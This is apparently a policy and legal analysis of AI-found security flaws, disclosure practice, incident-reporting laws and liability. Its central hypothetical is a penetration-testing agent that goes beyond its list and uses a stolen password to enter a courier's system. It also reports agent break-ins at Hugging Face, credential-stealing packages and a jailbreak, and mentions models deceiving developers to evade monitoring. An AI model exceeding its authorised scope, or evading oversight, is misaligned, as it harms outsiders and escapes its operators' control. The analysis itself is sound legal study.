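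The US government's messages about the flaws were confusing. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) issued a notice calling the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both could be true if the weakness endangers information that must stay secret for decades but not tomorrow's card payments. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

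The companies have a good reason to withhold the methods. Nobody can replace an algorithm across the internet in 30 days, so publishing an attack would expose people who have no quick fix. Defenders can start work without the details, because they are advised to move to the US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

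However, a bank with thousands of systems to convert needs to know where to start. If the weakness affects signatures, an attacker might be able to forge software updates, so the bank should convert its update systems first. If it affects encryption, an attacker could record messages now and read them once the attack becomes practical, so the bank should start with data that must stay secret for years. Anthropic and OpenAI can use what they know to plan their own work, while other organisations have to guess which systems to convert first.

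Secrecy also becomes less useful with time. Two companies found weaknesses within months, though not necessarily the same ones, and every other laboratory can learn from their announcement that such a search can succeed. The companies point out that there are also laboratories outside the United States.

They also say that people come to trust a system through repeated attempts to break it. Outsiders can share that trust only if they learn the results. The new standards are public, so anyone can test them, but HAWK's failure after two years of review is a reason for some caution about newer designs.

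Each company could publish a fingerprint of its written attack now and commit to releasing the text on a set date, after the most important systems have moved. Independent cryptographers could examine the work confidentially until then. This would let outsiders eventually check what the companies knew in December, without giving attackers the method today.

Another option is to tell a limited group first. In the PHP case, OpenAI worked with Wiz, Cloudflare and others to prepare protections before the flaws became public. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since turned that experience into a five-stage plan in which maintainers decide who learns first. Each extra recipient could leak the flaw, but a company like Cloudflare can block attacks on many websites whose owners haven't installed the fix.

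Anthropic also relaxed its disclosure rules for Project Glasswing in May. Partners originally had to keep their findings inside the programme, but Quartz (2026) reported that new terms let them share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public if they follow responsible disclosure standards. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had been privately pressing for this.

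### Telling governments early

From 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report any flaw in their digital products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. This duty is separate from the rules on reporting AI safety incidents.

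The duty doesn't cover the thousands of flaws in Anthropic's backlog unless attackers start using them. It applies to manufacturers rather than to whoever finds a flaw. It generally wouldn't apply to the two volunteers if they don't make money from the library, but a company that sells a product containing the library would have to report an exploited flaw in that product.

Dozens of security experts objected to the draft law's 24-hour rule in an open letter in October 2023. They feared that it would give many government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws, which intelligence services could misuse and thieves could steal. The final law lets the national team that receives a report delay sharing it with other countries' teams when there are good security reasons.

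Both fears have a precedent. The NSA developed an exploit for a flaw in Windows and lost control of it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017, and the WannaCry attack used it a month later to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

Early notice can still help, because a government can warn hospitals and power companies that the manufacturer may not know how to reach. The EU's rule also seems less risky than a duty to report every flaw, because it covers only flaws that at least one attacker can already exploit. But if a report naming the product and describing the flaw leaked, it could help attackers who don't yet have an exploit develop one with AI.

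The December case carries more of this risk, because the US government learned of weaknesses that no attacker is known to have used. OpenAI's disclosure policy similarly allows it, in some circumstances, to tell a government body about a flaw in ordinary software instead of telling the maintainers. Volunteers who maintain a library could then be among the last to hear about a flaw in it. Governments that want early reports could make this easier to accept by promising to use them only for defence, and by later publishing how long they knew about each flaw before its maker did.

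## Who answers when something goes wrong

The image library's volunteers can do little if a company or a government mishandles a flaw in their code. If an AI agent attacks someone's computer by mistake, the owner has a better chance of holding somebody to account, because laws already cover break-ins. But legislators wrote those laws with human intruders in mind, and several companies may have contributed to the mistake.

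Suppose a bank hires a security firm to test 256 internet addresses. The firm has passed a provider's vetting, and it uses an agent that a fourth company, the operator, runs on its own servers. The bank stopped renting one of the addresses in March, and a florist rents it now. The agent breaks into the florist's server and takes the online shop down for two days, which costs the florist $30,000. It also finds a password there and uses it to log in to a courier's booking system, which isn't at any of the 256 addresses.

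### What each company controlled and knew

| Company | What it controlled | What it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The list of addresses | Its own records showed that it had given up the address, but nobody looked |
| Security firm | Whether to check the list, the agent's instructions, when to stop | What the bank had told it |
| Operator | The firewall, the agent's tools and its logs | The addresses that the firm had entered |
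| Provider | The model's training, the filters, the vetting of the firm | That the firm does penetration testing, but not whose servers it tests |

The attack on the florist began with the bank's mistake, which the firm could have caught by asking the bank to place a code word on each server before the test. The agent followed its instructions in that attack, but it went beyond them in the courier's case. The operator's firewall could have stopped it there, or the provider's training might have. The two victims may therefore have claims against different companies.

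### Contracts and negligence

In a contract for this kind of test, the bank normally promises that it can authorise tests on every address it lists. It might also give the firm an indemnity, a commitment to repay the firm if that promise turns out to be false. Providers protect themselves too. OpenAI, for example, makes customers responsible for staying within scope. The florist can still sue, because the florist signed nothing, but the contracts determine who bears the cost afterwards. If the firm pays the florist $30,000 and the bank's indemnity is capped at $10,000, the firm loses $20,000.

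Insurance might cover some of the cost when something goes wrong. The law firm Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) says insurers will have to consider whether an intrusion by an AI model counts as an ordinary cyber event.

The florist would probably start by suing for negligence, and would have to show that a company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, suggested a test that courts still use as a guide. Under this test, leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose checking the list costs $200 in engineer's time, one list in 50 contains a stranger's server, and an attack on such a server does $30,000 of damage. The expected harm is $600, so skipping the check was careless.

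The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle. American and English courts generally restrict negligence claims for financial loss without injury or property damage, and it is often unclear whether lost data counts as damaged property. American law also allows claims for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's belongings. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) lists it among the claims that AI companies may face when their products use websites against the owner's wishes. This claim could suit the florist well because an honest mistake about who owns the property is generally no defence.

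The courier would have to answer the argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it acted on its own. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that courts should not accept that defence merely because the exact chain of events was new or obscure. *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that the publicity around that break-in will make it harder for the next company in OpenAI's position to plead ignorance. Both are lawyers' arguments rather than court rulings.

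An employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes some scholars' proposal to apply this rule to AI agents. Someone harmed by an agent would then need to show only that the agent had acted wrongfully. For now, the law treats an agent as a tool, so the injured party has to show that a person or company was at fault.

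### Whose permission counts

Breaking into a computer can also be a crime. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it an offence, among other things, to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Victims can sue under the Act, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

Whether a penetration test is a crime can therefore depend entirely on authorisation. The Act doesn't define "without authorization", as the digital rights group EFF complains in *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), so courts have had to work out what it means. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided in *Van Buren* that someone who may enter part of a system doesn't break the law by entering it for a bad reason. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, later held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that collecting public data from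 a website is not access without authorisation. The agent could therefore probably look at the florist's public shop page, but the *hiQ* ruling doesn't cover getting past a password.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 more explicitly requires a person who isn't entitled to control access to a computer to have consent from someone who is. The bank had no right to control access to the florist's server, so its signature could not authorise the attack in either country.

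Both laws also require intent. Under section 1 of the British Act, a person must mean to get access and know that the access is unauthorised. The firm's engineer believed the bank's list and so didn't commit that offence. The result is probably the same under the American law, because courts usually read criminal laws as requiring people to know the facts that make their conduct a crime. The prosecution doesn't need to prove malice, as the legal news site Above the Law points out. If the engineer saw the florist's name in the log an hour later and let the agent carry on, the mistake would no longer be honest, and a prosecutor might have a case in either country.

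### A break-in that nobody planned

The courier's case is harder because no person decided to enter its system. A recent American case addresses part of this problem by deciding who "accesses" a computer when an agent does the work. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided that the user accesses Amazon's computers and the assistant is only a tool. It relied on the fact that the user's browser, rather than Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left this ruling in place in September.

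The judges said they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), they also left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort, the branch of law that includes negligence and trespass. The agent in the bank's test connects from the operator's servers, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the firm or the operator accessed the courier's system.

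Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that the location of the servers should not matter. In Wu's view, a company that runs an agent should normally have the same permission as its user, as long as the agent is carrying out the user's task. This would protect an operator whose customer has permission, but not the operator here, because the firm had no permission to enter the courier's or the florist's system.

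A prosecutor would still have to prove intent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) said in August that no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. It suggests that a recklessness provision in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act might cover a company that disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. But that provision covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage. Being reckless about whether an agent will break in doesn't obviously count as intentional access.

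Cohen and colleagues also cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. The comparison is imperfect because Morris designed his program to get into other people's computers, while the firm gave its agent a list to stay within.

The same uncertainty applies to the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general consensus that they are unlikely to be CFAA violations, partly because no human decided to break in. The Institute for Law & AI's *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* finds a reasonable argument for applying the CFAA and calls for prosecutors to test it. It also calls for Congress to extend the Act to developers and users who recklessly cause unauthorised access through agents. Mishcon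 de Reya sees a similar gap in British law, which may not cover someone who carelessly releases a system that then attacks others.

The courier could not easily fill this gap by suing the provider under the CFAA, because the Act bars civil claims for negligent software design. Negligence law may fit better. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* makes this argument about OpenAI, because the company chose to disable safeguards and didn't contain the models adequately, and the harm fell on an outsider.

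### What research safe harbours cover

A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects people who look for flaws in good faith. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must be looking for flaws or fixing them, try to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of system safer. The policy does not protect someone who finds a flaw in order to demand money from the owner. Under the policy, prosecutors should also charge a person with unauthorised access only if that person knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, which helps the firm's engineer.

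But this policy covers only federal charges and doesn't change the law. State prosecutors don't have to follow it, and the florist could still sue. Britain's Act has no general defence for security research. Mishcon de Reya warns that an organisation that breaks in for defensive reasons would have to hope prosecutors use their discretion.

Many companies promise not to sue researchers who follow their published rules, but a company can make that promise only for its own systems. AI providers have similar arrangements for testing their models. GovConWire reports that Anthropic launched a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, where outside researchers can submit possible jailbreaks. Permission to test a model's safeguards doesn't allow a researcher to try the resulting exploit on somebody else's server.

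### When a developer must report

Three American states have passed laws that require AI developers to report some failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law?*, they must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

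New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which start in 2028.

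These duties fall on the companies that develop the models, so the bank, the firm and the operator would have nothing to report. Few failures of a defensive tool would require a report from the provider either. SB 53 would probably apply like this:

| Failure | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| An agent takes the florist's shop offline | No |
| A faulty AI-written patch causes heavy losses across an industry | Probably not, because the model attacked nobody |
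| A thief copies the model's weights and nobody gets hurt | No |
| The developer loses control of the model and someone dies as a result | Yes |
| The model carries out a cyberattack on its own that does more than $1 billion of damage | Yes |
| The model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test | Only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe |

Even the Hugging Face break-in probably did not qualify for reporting under SB 53, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How Should AI Companies Approach Internal Use Reporting Under SB 53?*. The law's computing threshold may exclude other serious incidents. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 doesn't require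 a report of an incident that involves only such models, however much damage they do.

California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend changes that would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI proposes making certain events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's controls, reportable even if they cause no harm. It also wants developers to have a duty to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents, since a company without that duty could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

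OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it defines these mainly as deaths, disrupted infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and harm to property or the environment. The European Commission interprets this duty to include serious cybersecurity breaches, though its interpretation doesn't bind the courts. The institute notes that OpenAI didn't report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public repository of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal credentials.

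### Government testing and the June suspension

A government can also examine a model before it causes harm. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up classified tests of models' cyber abilities and lets the head of the NSA decide which models need special attention. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, though prosecutors must still prove the same intent as before.

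Ten days later, the government used a different power, export control, to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. It cited national security authorities, though the statement doesn't name a particular law.

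Export rules can apply inside the United States because letting a foreign national use controlled technology there may count as a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that this can also affect a customer whose internal tools send its foreign employees' requests to a controlled model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. A bank whose overnight agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model on a Friday evening without notice.

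The directive gave no specifics about the government's concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be the Fable 5 jailbreak described earlier, and said the government had provided only verbal evidence. It argued that every provider's safeguards have some narrow weakness, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the process to be transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts.

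*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, four days after the partial return of Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter to Anthropic that talks had brought "significant progress". ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* adds that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access. Because the dispute ended in a negotiation, it did not settle how far export law lets the government recall a model the public already uses. The dispute also makes the "voluntary" testing in the June order look less voluntary, since developers now know the government has another way to stop a release.

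### What an independent audit can examine

An audit could tell the public whether a provider's safeguards work without revealing every detail to attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, with access to non-public information. An auditor could look at records of who got trusted access, test whether the filters block what the company says they block, and interview staff about how they handle warnings. The paper also recommends that audits cover models a company uses only internally, which would have included the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

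Even a thorough audit of the provider would not have found the florist's address on the bank's list. When customers keep their own logs, an auditor at the provider can also learn less about how people use a model.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend soon for the leading developers, auditors get more access and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. A finding can become outdated within days if the company changes its model or filters, so under the proposal, findings would expire when the conditions behind them no longer hold.

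An auditor who depends on the company for payment and access has a reason to be lenient. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, described earlier, had some of these limits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. They also propose a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, while the public might see only a summary or redacted version.

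### Whether developers or users should pay

The argument for making developers pay is strongest when their models harm outsiders. Only the developer can retrain the model, and it can spread the cost of accidents across all its customers. If it doesn't have to pay for this harm, it has less reason to prevent it. The *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, proposes liability without negligence. Developers that publish a model's weights would have to pay for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years, however careful they had been. The bill would exempt users and void contracts that require others to indemnify a frontier developer.

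Exempting users from liability in a case like the florist's would remove the firm's reason to be careful. In the earlier example, the firm would save $200 by not checking the list, while the provider would bear the expected $600 of harm. The provider can't check the list itself without knowing what the bank rents, so it might block more penetration tests, adding to the false refusals defenders already face.

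Making users pay puts the cost on the people who choose the targets and are responsible for getting permission. But a small security firm can't inspect a model's training, and it may go bankrupt before the florist gets any money. Joint and several liability reduces the bankruptcy risk to victims by letting them collect the full amount from any responsible company. If a court blamed the bank for 60% of the florist's $30,000 loss and the firm for 40%, and the firm had no money, the bank would have to pay the full $30,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026) would allow this among the companies involved in supplying a harmful model.

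Other proposals would protect developers. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act Would Require AI Developers to List Training Data* (2025) describes a bill that would shield them from some lawsuits if they published how they train their models and what the models are meant to do. This could help a security firm choose a suitable model, but the courier had no part in that choice.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The rule would probably help the courier more than the florist, because the agent attacked the florist on instructions. The bank and the firm would still have a reason to check their lists, and the provider would have a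 stronger reason to train models that stay within scope. That seems fairer than making either side pay for everything. But the courier would need the agent's logs, which the operator holds, to show that the agent had acted on its own rather than on a careless instruction.
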